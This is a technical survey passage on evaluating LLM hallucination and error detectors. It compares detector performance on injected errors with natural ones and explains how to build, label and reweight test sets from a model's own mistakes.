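Scores on natural errors may not match those in ordinary use either. Strong translation models rarely hallucinate, so the researchers chose only about a quarter of the translations uniformly at random. To find more errors, they picked the rest with the help of detectors, including most of the ones they were testing.

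### Moving the error out of the answer

*Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to inject errors without changing the model's answer. A Google language model received arguments on both sides of a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and had to restate them all without adding any. An extra argument counted as a hallucination and a missing one as a coverage error.

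To make an injected error, the researchers took a correct answer and edited the list of arguments. If they deleted an argument, the part of the answer that restated it became a hallucination. If they added one, the answer had a coverage error. The answer itself didn't change, so its length and wording couldn't reveal the error.

None of the three detectors tested uses sampling. One counts the words that the answer and the arguments share. Another, called salience, uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each word of the arguments influenced each word of the answer. The third is a language model tuned as a classifier on 503 examples, some correct and some with injected errors. The table gives AUROC, and every column uses the same kind of correct answers.

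| Detector | Hallucinations: injected | Hallucinations: natural | Coverage errors: injected | Coverage errors: natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.772 | 0.840 | 0.890 | 0.795 |
| Salience | 0.736 | 0.808 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| Classifier | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.905 |

The classifier came first in every column, so the injected test would have led to the right choice. But that test overstated how good the classifier was. The classifier ranked 0.2% of pairs wrongly on injected hallucinations and 4.7% on natural ones. It had trained on errors made in the same way as the injected test errors, which probably helped it on that test.

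The two detectors that require no training did better on natural hallucinations than on injected ones. Injected errors therefore aren't always easier to find than natural ones, even when the correct answers stay the same.

The table includes only the clear-cut natural errors. Chang and colleagues made a separate group for partial errors (such as slightly changing the meaning by replacing "consensus" with "unanimity"), repetitions, and arguments attributed to the wrong side. On this group, the classifier's AUROC was 0.851 for hallucinations but only 0.756 for coverage errors, below the 0.834 for word overlap. The classifier's clear lead therefore held for natural errors that resembled the injected ones, but not for all natural errors. The researchers caution that people often disagreed about the ambiguous cases, so some of the drop may come from the labels.

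### Bugs that people inserted

In one study of code review, the injected errors were harder for people to find than the natural ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT generates several critiques and keeps one with a good score, but it isn't a sampling-based detector because it doesn't compare repeated answers from ChatGPT.

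The researchers at OpenAI used two sets of bugs:

- For the inserted bugs, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle mistakes. The researchers asked them to check that an LLM critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although they didn't strictly enforce this.
- The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own. They came from tasks where a human rater had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

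The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot, partly because the researchers chose only natural bugs that a person had already found. Natural bugs that nobody had noticed might be much harder to spot.

Contractors compared critiques without knowing which came from a model and which from a human. They preferred the model critiques more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural bugs. Since 50% would mean no preference, the models' advantage was less than half as large on natural bugs.

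These are preference rates, not detection rates, so they depend on the human critiques as well as the models'. If people do worse on inserted bugs, a model can win more often on those bugs without finding a larger share of them. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs, which may have given it an advantage on them.

There is also evidence that results carry over. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless, and most of those tasks didn't involve code. Training on inserted bugs clearly helped it find some natural errors, but the number it found doesn't show how many it missed.

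### Training on injected errors

Injected errors can make good training data even if they make a misleading test. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics on unaltered answers, and those critics performed worse, possibly because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. Chang and colleagues got mixed results when they added 70 examples with natural errors to their classifier's training data. The classifier's AUROC on clear-cut natural errors rose from 0.905 to 0.956 for coverage errors but fell from 0.953 to 0.920 for hallucinations.

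The most detailed test of this kind of training is *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026). It uses peer reviews of machine learning papers, written by people for the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences. A language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote sentences in the reviews to include false or unsupported claims about the paper, following instructions for 205 specific types of error, such as replacing the year of a citation. The researchers then trained detectors, none of which uses sampling, to recognise the altered reviews.

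A detector trained this way might learn Qwen's writing style rather than how to check claims. To test this, Lin and colleagues had Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B inject the errors instead. On NeurIPS reviews, the detector's F1 was 89.8% with Qwen's errors, 87.8% with Mistral's and 91.7% with Llama's. The results on ICLR reviews were just as stable.

They conclude that the detector doesn't exploit superficial features of the wording, but the test only rules out a strong dependence on features peculiar to Qwen. All three models followed the same instructions, and in every case a model rewrote a sentence in a review written by a person. A detector that flagged rewritten sentences could therefore do well on all three sets.

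The test on real reviews is more convincing because nobody inserted the errors. Without seeing any detector's output, two experts compared 1,161 NeurIPS reviews with the papers and found 20 reviews with errors. The detectors had trained only on altered ICLR reviews. The table compares their results on the real reviews with their results on altered NeurIPS reviews, and adds two models that were prompted but not trained for the task. The false positive rates on altered reviews follow from the published precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of altered and unaltered reviews.

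| Detector | Recall: injected | Recall: real | False positive rate: injected | False positive rate: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 85% | 100% (20 of 20) | 13% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 87% | 80% (16 of 20) | 11% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 61% | 95% (19 of 20) | 36% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 92% | 100% (20 of 20) | about 80% | 33.0% |

The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 real errors. A detector that flagged 22% of reviews at random would almost never do that, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The model also can't be relying only on recognising rewritten sentences.

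But 20 errors are too few to establish perfect recall. If the true recall is *r*, the chance of finding all 20 is $r^{20}$. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of *r* that makes this chance 2.5%:

$$r = 0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83$$

The true recall could therefore be as low as about 83%, so the 85% from the injected test is still possible. The corresponding interval for the smaller trained model is 56% to 94%, which includes its 87% recall on injected errors. These results show no clear sign that recall changed for either trained detector.

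The injected test exaggerated the benefit of training. We can measure this with recall minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for random flagging and 1 for a perfect detector. Training Qwen3-32B raised this figure from 0.25 to 0.72 on altered reviews, but only from 0.65 to 0.78 on real ones, because the untrained model was already fairly good at those. Injected errors seem to have been harder than real ones for the untrained model, and training removed most of the extra difficulty.

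Human reviewers, not a language model, made the real errors in this test. The result supports using injected errors to train a detector for human mistakes. It is weaker evidence about detecting LLM errors, and it doesn't show whether a model's samples would reveal the model's own errors.

### Why false alarms can change

Replacing the errors in a test set can't change the false positive rate if the threshold and the correct answers stay the same.

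Venkat and Anjali's database test comes close to this ideal because GPT-5.1 wrote the correct answers in both parts. Their system, which uses sampling as one component, withheld similar shares of correct answers in both parts, but its recall was far lower on GPT-5.1's own errors than on injected ones.

In the peer-review test, by contrast, the false positive rates changed a lot, even though the correct examples in both parts were unaltered NeurIPS reviews. For the part with injected errors, Lin and colleagues kept only reviews whose main points matched the meta-review, the summary that accompanies the decision on a paper. Those reviews may be more reliable than average, which could explain why the trained detectors raised more false alarms on real reviews. This selection doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-120B raised far fewer, so the two parts may have differed in other ways.

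Tests with injected errors can also contain too few of the false alarms that real text causes. Lin and colleagues inspected the flagged reviews and found that some reviewers had quoted exaggerated claims from the paper they were reviewing. The claims were unsupported, but the reviewers hadn't invented them.

### From high precision to one alarm in fourteen

The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 of the 1,161 real reviews, and 20 of them contained an error. Its precision was therefore

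$$\frac{20}{20+252} \approx 0.07$$

The detector's precision was 0.87 on the injected test but fell on real reviews, mostly because of the base rate. Half the reviews in the injected test had errors, compared with 1.7% of the real ones. If the detector had kept its injected-test recall and false positive rate, its precision on the real reviews would have been about 0.10. Much of the remaining drop comes from its higher false positive rate on real reviews.

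A separate check gave a similar figure. Lin and colleagues inspected 200 passages that their detector had flagged in a larger collection of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11 errors, or 5.5%. In one, the reviewer referred to the language model as Phi-3, but the paper had used Phi-2.

A detector with a precision of 7% can still be useful as a first filter, since people would check only 272 reviews instead of 1,161. Rare errors don't always mean low precision, since Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt, found 17 of the 20 errors with three false alarms, a precision of 85%. Lin and colleagues don't report its results on injected errors, so we can't tell whether it would also have done better in a test on those.

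In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) faced the same problem in Sinhala-to-English translation. They injected errors into English reference translations by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites and exchanging subjects with objects. To create more injected errors for both training and testing, they had a translation model rewrite some of the English at a high temperature. The detector reads a single translation and marks the words that look wrong, without comparing samples.

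The detector's AUROC on the injected errors was 0.970. A version trained and tested without the Sinhala source still scored 0.850, so the altered English contained strong surface clues. The full detector also used the source, since its AUROC fell to about 0.5 when the researchers removed the Sinhala or replaced it with another sentence.

They then ran the detector on 1,485 sentences from each of eight real translation systems. It flagged between 51 and 433 sentences per system, but nobody labelled these translations, so the detector's recall and precision on natural errors are unknown.

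We can't learn much about the best systems from the number of alarms. The detector flags about 4.5% of correct reference translations, so it would raise about 67 alarms in 1,485 sentences even if every translation were correct. The two NLLB systems had 51 and 70 alarms. These could all be false, or the detector could behave differently on machine translations than on references.

Precision would probably be low on real translations even if recall and the false positive rate carried over exactly. In one test on injected errors, a detector had a recall of 97.7%, a false positive rate of about 5.3% and a precision of 95%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to about 27% if 2% of real translations contained hallucinations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that thresholds chosen on their balanced injected data flag too many real translations.

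### What carries over

Large differences between detectors seem more likely than small ones to carry over to natural errors. Chang and colleagues' classifier led by about 10 points or more on injected errors and still came first on clear-cut natural errors. In Dale and colleagues' main comparison, the top detector on the damaged model led by only one point for hallucinations and the top one for omissions led by four, and neither came first on natural errors. Even a large lead may disappear on kinds of natural error that the injected test leaves out.

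No standard adjustment converts recall on injected errors into recall on natural ones. Recall was sharply lower on natural errors in Venkat and Anjali's test, showed no clear change for the trained peer-review detectors, and was higher for one of the untrained ones. A developer therefore needs enough natural errors to estimate recall on them with a reasonably narrow interval.

The false positive rate is easier to measure because it requires only correct answers, which are usually plentiful. It should carry over if those answers come from the same source in both tests and the detector's settings don't change. Precision doesn't carry over when the base rate changes, but a developer can recalculate it from the detection rate, the false positive rate and an estimate of how often errors occur in use.

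For sampling-based detectors, recall is the least certain figure. The rough estimate from Venkat and Anjali's data implies a larger drop in recall than any measured here for detectors that don't use sampling.

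## How can a test set be built from a model's own errors?

To find out how a detector will perform in use, a developer needs errors that the target model made in that use, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them. The most direct way to collect them has four steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the intended use.
2. Have the target model answer them with the temperature, instructions and tools that it will have in use.
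3. Pick a random portion of the answers and label each one right or wrong.
4. Send each of those prompts to the model again, perhaps 15 times, and record how many of the new answers repeat the original one.

### Finding the prompts

A company that already runs a service can take prompts from its logs. OpenAI does this to test new models before release, using a method called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another, while the earlier turns stay fixed. In a long conversation, those turns include earlier replies from the old model, so the user may be following up on something the new model would never have written. OpenAI uses the method to estimate how often a new model will misbehave, but annotators could also check the new model's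 replies for factual errors.

Developers without logs can use public conversations. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported using prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to predict the rates of undesirable behaviour in its own traffic. In 95% of cases, the prediction was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so this is accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones. But a base rate that may be 11 times too high or too low is too rough for calculating precision.

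Another option is to use a ready-made set of labelled conversations, such as the AuthenHallu benchmark from *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025). The prompts are realistic, but the labels apply only to the models the users were talking to.

### Labelling and resampling

Judging an answer as a whole is easier to get right than listing all its faults. For *OptArgus* (2026), which covers errors in turning practical problems into mathematical optimization models, 13 LLMs produced 484 outputs each. Experts gave these 6,292 outputs coarse labels because one output could contain several interacting errors and similar error subtypes were hard to tell apart.

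Annotators should also settle on their own answer before they read the model's. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to answer medical exam questions and assess GPT-4's written answers to them. For the last 170 questions, they warned the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on this set. After the warning, one clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. This clinician may have been trusting fluent wrong answers too much before the warning, but the other clinicians' figures hardly changed, and the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones.

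Step 4 should resample the right answers as well as the wrong ones, because the consistency of the right answers determines how many false alarms a sampling-based detector raises. Tan and colleagues resampled only the wrong answers, which was enough for sorting errors. It's better to record the count, such as 12 out of 15, than a label like "self-consistent", because the label depends on the number of samples. The detector should get a separate batch of samples. If the same batch supplies both the count and the detector's score, chance variation in that batch will make the two look more closely related than they are.

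### Why a new model needs a new test set

Each label applies to a particular answer, and a new model will write different answers. Developers can keep the prompts and any reference answers, but they have to repeat the other steps. Changing the temperature or the instructions can also make this necessary, since it changes both the answers and how often the model repeats them.

Keeping the old answers would also preserve the old mix of errors. Larger models make fewer inconsistent errors, so a set built from a small model's answers would contain too many of the errors that sampling finds easily.

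*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) provides related evidence from training classifiers. It separates errors a model makes because it doesn't know the answer from errors it makes despite knowing it. Classifiers trained on examples labelled for a particular model detected the second kind much better than classifiers trained on a generic set of true and false answers, which can't show what a given model knows.

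### What a hundred errors cost

If a share π of the answers is wrong, finding *k* errors takes about *k*/π labelled answers. For a model that erred as rarely as the human peer reviewers in the study by Lin and colleagues, with a base rate of 1.7%, finding 100 errors would take

$$\frac{100}{0.017} \approx 5{,}900 \text{ labelled answers}$$

The time per answer varies widely. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), experts took about six minutes per answer, so the work here would take 590 hours. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAGTruth's annotators were paid $25 an hour. At that wage, 590 hours would cost nearly $15,000. Recchia and colleagues' clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. At that pace, one clinician would need about 2,850 hours.

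Even 100 errors give only a rough estimate of recall. If the detector catches half of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

Most of this money is spent confirming correct answers. A screening detector can reduce the waste if annotators also check some of the answers it doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 90 of the 100 errors and 1,160 of the 5,800 correct answers. Annotators label all 1,250 flagged answers and a random tenth of the other 4,650, or 1,715 answers in total. Each error found in the random tenth then counts as ten, to account for errors in the answers nobody labeled.

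The estimate is right on average but varies a lot from one random sample to the next. The screening missed ten errors, and there is about a 35% chance that none of them is in the random tenth. The test set would then contain no errors that the screening detector misses, so a similar detector would look perfect on it.

### Asking harder questions

Developers can also find errors faster by choosing prompts that the model often gets wrong. The AIME problems, on which GPT-4o was wrong 86% of the time, are an extreme case. Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024), in *HaluEval-Wild*, looked for hard prompts among about 100,000 real conversations between users and ChatGPT:

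1. They searched for replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which often indicate that ChatGPT found a request difficult. They trained a classifier on the results, and it picked out 8,067 requests.
2. GPT-4 sorted these into five types: information outside the model's training data, complex reasoning, inappropriate content, images or sound, and requests that are confused or contain false statements.
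3. Experts checked the sorting. The researchers then kept only requests on which Alpaca, a weak early model, hallucinated, until they had 100 of each type.

GPT-4-Turbo hallucinated on 18.6% of the requests and Mistral 7B on 57.4%. At GPT-4-Turbo's rate, finding 100 errors takes about 540 labels instead of 5,900. Alpaca hallucinated on 99.2%, but this is a poor measure of its overall hallucination rate because the researchers had discarded the requests it handled well.

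Because the search starts from apologies, it probably misses replies in which ChatGPT confidently repeated a misconception, so the set may have too few self-consistent errors. The set also has 100 requests of each type, but real users don't make each type equally often. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requests chosen to cause hallucinations may not represent everyday use.

GPT-4 labels each answer by comparing it with a reference that GPT-4 also wrote, using web search results. Experts checked 20 of these references and found a hallucination in one. An answer stating that the model can't fulfil the request counts as correct.

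The error rate on a test set doesn't show which kinds of error the set contains. Ganesh and colleagues point out that models can have similar accuracy on two benchmarks but make much more consistent errors on one of them.

### Withholding the source text

For PsiloQA, Rykov and colleagues made ordinary questions harder by hiding the text that answers them. GPT-4o read a Wikipedia passage and wrote three questions of varying difficulty, with answers. Then 24 other models answered the questions without seeing the passage. GPT-4o compared their answers with the passage and with its own answer, and marked the words that didn't match. Filters removed refusals, subjective questions and questions that make no sense without the passage. About four fifths of the remaining answers contain an error.

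PsiloQA covers 14 languages and roughly 70,000 answers, and Rykov and colleagues estimate that labelling it with GPT-4o cost $535. They put the cost of labelling RAGTruth's question-answering part at about $3,000 and call PsiloQA more than 17 times cheaper, but by their figures it was 5.6 times cheaper in total, or over 60 times cheaper per answer.

To check the labels, three people marked the errors in 100 English answers. On average, 77% of the characters marked by either of two people were marked by both. The same measure of overlap was 71% between GPT-4o's markings and the three people's combined markings. The other 13 languages had no such check.

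PsiloQA over-represents errors from missing knowledge, and these may also be less consistent than other errors, because a model that has to guess may guess differently each time. The set could therefore overstate how well a sampling-based detector works. This is only a suspicion, because Rykov and colleagues didn't measure how often the models repeated their errors. The set also can't be used to test how well a detector catches errors made by a model that has the source text and misreads it.

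Rykov and colleagues also used PsiloQA as training data. They trained one small model on its English part and another on RAGTruth, then tested both on Mu-SHROOM, another set of model answers. The errors marked by the PsiloQA-trained model had a 59% overlap with the human markings, compared with 40% for the RAGTruth-trained model. On two other test sets, the two models differed by less than three points. Rykov and colleagues had chosen PsiloQA's models from those used for Mu-SHROOM, so part of the large gain on Mu-SHROOM may come from training and testing on the same models' errors.

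### Tasks designed to produce checkable errors

Kamoi and colleagues wanted tasks that LLMs often fail but people can mark with little disagreement. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, has three:

- Write a maths word problem and its solution, following several requirements, such as including a particular number.
- Check every piece of information in a claim against the supplied evidence, and explain the reasoning.
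- Answer a factual question, unless the question itself contains a factual mistake. GPT-4 planted small mistakes in some of the questions, but the errors in the answers are the models' own.

In the test set built by Kamoi and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 62% of its 420 prompts incorrectly, and Llama 2 70B answered 81% of its 480 incorrectly. At GPT-4's error rate, labelling only about 160 answers would yield 100 errors. One expert labelled each answer and another verified it. The team had to discard only 3.8% of cases for faults outside their criteria or for subjectivity.

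Twelve LLMs then judged whether each answer contained an error. The table shows precision and recall for three of them on GPT-4's answers, averaged over four prompts. The GPT-4 used as a detector is a later version than the one that wrote the answers.

| Task | Share of answers with an error | GPT-4 as detector: precision, recall | Claude 3 Opus: precision, recall | Llama 2 13B: precision, recall |
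|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | 62% | 89%, 60% | 95%, 36% | 63%, 52% |
| Checking claims | 63% | 95%, 12% | 78%, 39% | 62%, 73% |
| Spotting faulty questions | 62% | 88%, 13% | 75%, 26% | 62%, 81% |

Kamoi and colleagues emphasise that strong models miss most errors, which is a real problem. They also emphasise that detectors often have a lower F1 than random guessing, but this comparison is misleading when most answers in the test set are wrong, because a detector can then get a high F1 by flagging most answers. On the faulty questions, Llama 2 13B has an F1 of 0.70 and GPT-4 only 0.22. Yet Llama's precision is the same as the share of wrong answers, so its flags don't help identify which answers are wrong. GPT-4 misses about seven errors in eight, but nearly nine in ten of the answers it flags are wrong.

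Kamoi and colleagues also tried self-consistency, with five samples from the detector, and found no improvement. They resampled the detector's verdict rather than the target model's answer, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4's own samples would have exposed its errors.

ReaLMistake would need some changes to test that. Two samples for the first task will contain different maths problems even if both are good, so disagreement between them doesn't indicate an error. The other two tasks are more suitable because their samples can reach conflicting verdicts. The mix of errors also reflects the design of the tasks. For example, 57% of GPT-4's maths problems broke one of the stated requirements, which may be much less common in ordinary use. Newer models may also make fewer errors on these tasks, so a developer would have to measure the error rate again before assuming that errors will be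 easy to collect.

### Keeping the questions a model got wrong

If a question set has an answer key, the simplest method is to run the model on it and keep mostly the questions it gets wrong. Recchia and colleagues did this for one of the five datasets in *FindTheFlaws*, choosing 319 medical exam questions so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them according to the key.

A test set built from a model's failures also collects questions where the answer key is wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the key is wrong on another 20 that the model gets right. Grading against the key will mark 120 answers as wrong, and 20 of those (17%) will be correct, although the key is wrong on only 2% of all the questions. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 questions because neither of two clinicians had chosen the official answer. Some of those questions may have been correctly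 keyed but very hard, so removing them could also have removed some of GPT-4's real errors.

The other four datasets in *FindTheFlaws* also have expert annotations, but their errors are less natural:

- For CELS, which covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to argue for both of the possible answers to each question. Half of the 452 arguments therefore defend the wrong answer because the prompt required it. Reviewers found 39% of the sentences flawed and disagreed about another 18%.
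- The remaining three contain mathematics, science and Python solutions with deliberate flaws. GPT-4 drafted the flaws, and people checked or revised them. For the Python set, Recchia and colleagues kept only bugs that GPT-4 failed to notice afterwards, which makes them harder than average for GPT-4.

These sets were built to test whether a model can find the flaw in a long argument, and they are useful for that. But only the medical set shows the mistakes GPT-4 makes when it tries to answer correctly.

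### Choosing the most common wrong answer

A developer can also sample many answers to each question and choose one of the wrong ones. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) built the CriticBench benchmark this way in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*. They drew 64 samples from Google's PaLM 2 models for each GSM8K maths problem and each TruthfulQA question, then took the most common wrong answer, because a randomly chosen one might be too obviously wrong to make a good test.

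Luo and colleagues' rule over-represents repeated errors. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time, one wrong answer 30% of the time, and four other wrong answers 5% of the time each. If we draw its errors at random, 60% will be the common one, but if we use the rule, all of them will be. The chosen errors will be harder for sampling-based detectors to catch than the ones they replace.

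A further step has the opposite effect, because it removes all self-consistent errors. Luo and colleagues divided the number of right answers to each question by the number of times the most common wrong answer appeared, and kept questions with a ratio close to 1. One question they kept, about the price of razors in a buy-one-get-one-free sale, has a ratio of 0.93. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, the ratio is 0, so the question is removed.

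Selecting questions by this ratio also makes them useless for testing sampling-based detectors. When the ratio is 1, the right answer and the chosen wrong answer occur equally often, so equal shares of the samples contradict them. A score based on those shares can't tell them apart, and its AUROC will be close to 0.5. This isn't a problem for the models CriticBench was meant to test, which judge an answer by reasoning about it. A developer who wants to test sampling-based detectors should choose the common wrong answers but not select questions by ratio.

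### Correcting the mix by weighting

Every shortcut changes the mix of errors, but a developer who knows the natural mix can correct for it. Suppose a detector catches 5% of self-consistent errors and 80% of inconsistent ones. On a test set where 10% of the errors are self-consistent, its recall is

$$0.10 \times 5\% + 0.90 \times 80\% = 72.5\%$$

If 40% of the errors in use are self-consistent, its recall there is

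$$0.40 \times 5\% + 0.60 \times 80\% = 50\%$$

The same correction works with individual errors. Each error gets a weight equal to its kind's share of errors in use divided by that kind's share in the test set. The weight is 40/10 = 4 for self-consistent errors and 60/90 = 2/3 for inconsistent ones. In a test set of 200 errors, the detector catches 1 of the 20 self-consistent errors and 144 of the 180 inconsistent ones. The weighted count is 1 × 4 + 144 × 2/3 = 100, or half of the 200.

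The natural shares, 40% and 60% here, have to come from a random labelled sample of the model's answers in use, because the shares in the elicited set depend on how it was built. The errors in both sets also have to be sorted using the same number of samples per question and the same temperature, or the two kinds of error won't be the same in each set.

Weighting therefore saves less labelling than it seems to. Suppose the random sample contains 50 errors, which takes about 2,900 labels at a base rate of 1.7%. If 20 of them are self-consistent, the 95% interval for the self-consistent share of natural errors runs from about 26% to 54%. That uncertainty alone leaves the detector's recall between 40% and 60%, and adding the uncertainty from the 200 elicited errors widens the interval to about 39% to 61%. Measuring recall directly on the 50 natural errors would give about 36% to 64%, so the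 200 extra errors narrow the estimate only slightly. They are more useful for learning how well the detector does on each kind of error.

The correction also assumes that self-consistent and inconsistent errors are each as easy to catch in the test set as in use, which may not be true. An error that a model makes in 14 of 15 samples and one that it makes in 3 of 15 both count as inconsistent, but the first is much harder to catch. If hard prompts produce more of the less frequent kind, the weighted recall will still be too high. Sorting errors into narrower bands by how often they appear in the samples reduces this problem, but each band then needs enough errors of its own.

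The false positive rate needs no such correction if the developer measures it on the correct answers in the random sample. At a base rate of 1.7%, those 2,900 labeled answers include about 2,850 correct ones. Correct answers to hard prompts are a poor substitute, because a model that often gets a question wrong tends to contradict itself across samples, even when the answer being checked is correct.

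## How can injected errors be made realistic, and how can that be checked?

Some experiments need errors in places the researchers have chosen. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for mistakes in GPT-5's worked solutions, which came in six formats, such as a plain chain of steps or a plan followed by its execution. To compare the formats fairly, the researchers needed flawed solutions with exactly one error each, at a known step. GPT-5's natural errors are hard to control, so the researchers inserted one error into each of 42 correct solutions and checked the results by hand. People found errors more easily in the plain chains, although they preferred the plans.

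Injection also lets researchers balance the types of error in a test set. The HaluCheck benchmark from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* balances obvious, moderate and subtle errors. But errors that look subtle to the designers may not be hard to detect. In factual texts, the 14 models tested caught on average 88% of the obvious errors, 77% of the moderate ones and 82% of the subtle ones. The paper's example of a subtle case has six separate alterations, which may explain why such cases were easier to detect than the moderate ones.

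Cost is another reason. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) paid about $0.008 to generate each example and $0.20 to have people label one.

### Altering the model's own answers

If researchers alter text that people wrote, the wrong answers may look nothing like the target model's. Zhang and colleagues therefore started from the target model's replies. They had GPT-4 act as a chatbot that answers from supplied facts, then rewrite each reply twice, once to make it faithful to those facts and once to introduce an error. The prompt didn't list kinds of error. Because both versions are rewrites, a detector can't succeed just by recognising rewritten text.

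They trained a small detector on these rewrites and tested it on 312 human-labelled, unaltered replies from the chatbot. Its F1, averaged over right and wrong replies, was 0.762. It scored 0.702 when trained instead on HaluEval's injected errors, and 0.625 when trained on errors from FADE, an older method that swaps names and other entities.

These rewrites would make a poor test set, though. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 examples of each kind, 95% of the replies that should have contained an error did, but only 51% of the "faithful" ones were faithful. If those labelling mistakes were unrelated to a detector's score, they would reduce an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.64. The researchers intended the data for training, not evaluation. A safer test set would start with replies that people have confirmed as correct and alter only some of them.

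### Matching the style of correct answers

Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to remove differences in style by describing the correct answers to the model that writes the errors. Their method has four steps:

1. An LLM reads the correct replies in batches and lists features of their style, such as being short and friendly. It then merges the lists into a few guidelines.
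2. A second prompt gives an LLM these guidelines, a correct reply, and a description and example of one kind of error.
3. The LLM writes several wrong replies. In the paper's example, "Chris Brown sings it" becomes "LeBron James sings it".
4. The same LLM scores the candidates for how false and how plausible they are, and the program keeps the best one.

Six LLMs wrote errors for three sets of conversations, and a separate detector was trained on each LLM's errors. The table shows how the detectors did on OpenDialKG, a set of conversations about films, books, sport and music.

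| LLM that wrote the training errors | F1 on errors from the same LLM | Average F1 on errors from the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.977 | 0.651 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.955 | 0.797 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.932 | 0.814 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Mistral Large | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.870 | 0.841 |

The detector trained on Llama 2 13B's errors had the best score on its own LLM's errors but the worst on other LLMs' errors, where its F1 was 0.651. If at least half the test replies contain errors, flagging every reply would do better, with an F1 of at least 0.667. A developer who tested the detector only on Llama 2 13B's errors would have thought it nearly perfect. It seems to have learned patterns specific to that LLM's replies more than how to recognise a false reply.

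Lin and colleagues' peer-review detector lost at most two points when a different model injected the errors. In that study, the models changed sentences in human-written reviews. Xie and colleagues' models wrote whole replies, which may have contained more patterns specific to each model.

The style guidelines did not clearly help. Averaged over the three sets of conversations, detectors trained on errors written with the guidelines scored 0.846 on other LLMs' errors, while detectors trained on errors written without them scored 0.867. Mixing errors from several LLMs raised the score to 0.878, so using several LLMs may help more than style instructions. The guidelines made the errors only slightly harder to detect, with an average F1 of 0.908 instead of 0.917. Leaving out the descriptions of error types had a bigger effect, raising F1 to 0.973.

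Xie and colleagues chose the error types themselves and generated equal numbers of each. They acknowledge that the types may occur at very different rates in practice.

### Learning from real errors

With enough real errors, a program can learn what to inject. Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018) did this in *Wronging a Right* for the grammatical mistakes of people learning English. They trained a translation model to turn corrected versions of learners' sentences back into the faulty originals, then ran it on other correct text. It turned "At the moment I'm in Spain" into "During the moment I'm in Spain", a mistake a learner might make.

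*Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to tables of data. BART, an older rule-based program, might change the film title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX". Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model, TableEG, on 12 tables in which people had marked the real errors. TableEG might replace the title with that of another film, "The Truman Show", or change a running time from 142 minutes to 521.

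Neither study is about LLM errors, but both include checks that would also work for them.

### Can people tell the difference?

Kasewa and colleagues mixed 50 injected errors with 50 real ones and asked one person to pick out the injected ones, flagging only sentences they felt confident about. They ran this test three times, once for each way of decoding the translation model's output. The published precision and recall give these counts:

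| Decoding method | Injected errors flagged | Real errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Sampling at low temperature | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Beam search | 7 of 50 | 7 of 50 |

They report that the evaluator's best F1 was 0.39 and conclude that most of the sentences pass for human. Calling every sentence injected would score 0.67 without distinguishing any of them, so the counts are more useful than F1. With beam search, the evaluator did no better than chance. With greedy decoding, the evaluator flagged injected errors about four times as often as real ones, which is unlikely to be luck. So the evaluator could recognise some of the greedy sentences but missed most of them.

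One evaluator's judgment is limited evidence, and a person who sees one answer at a time may miss patterns, such as the injected answers being six words longer on average. A text-only control would detect that difference, so it makes sense to run both checks.

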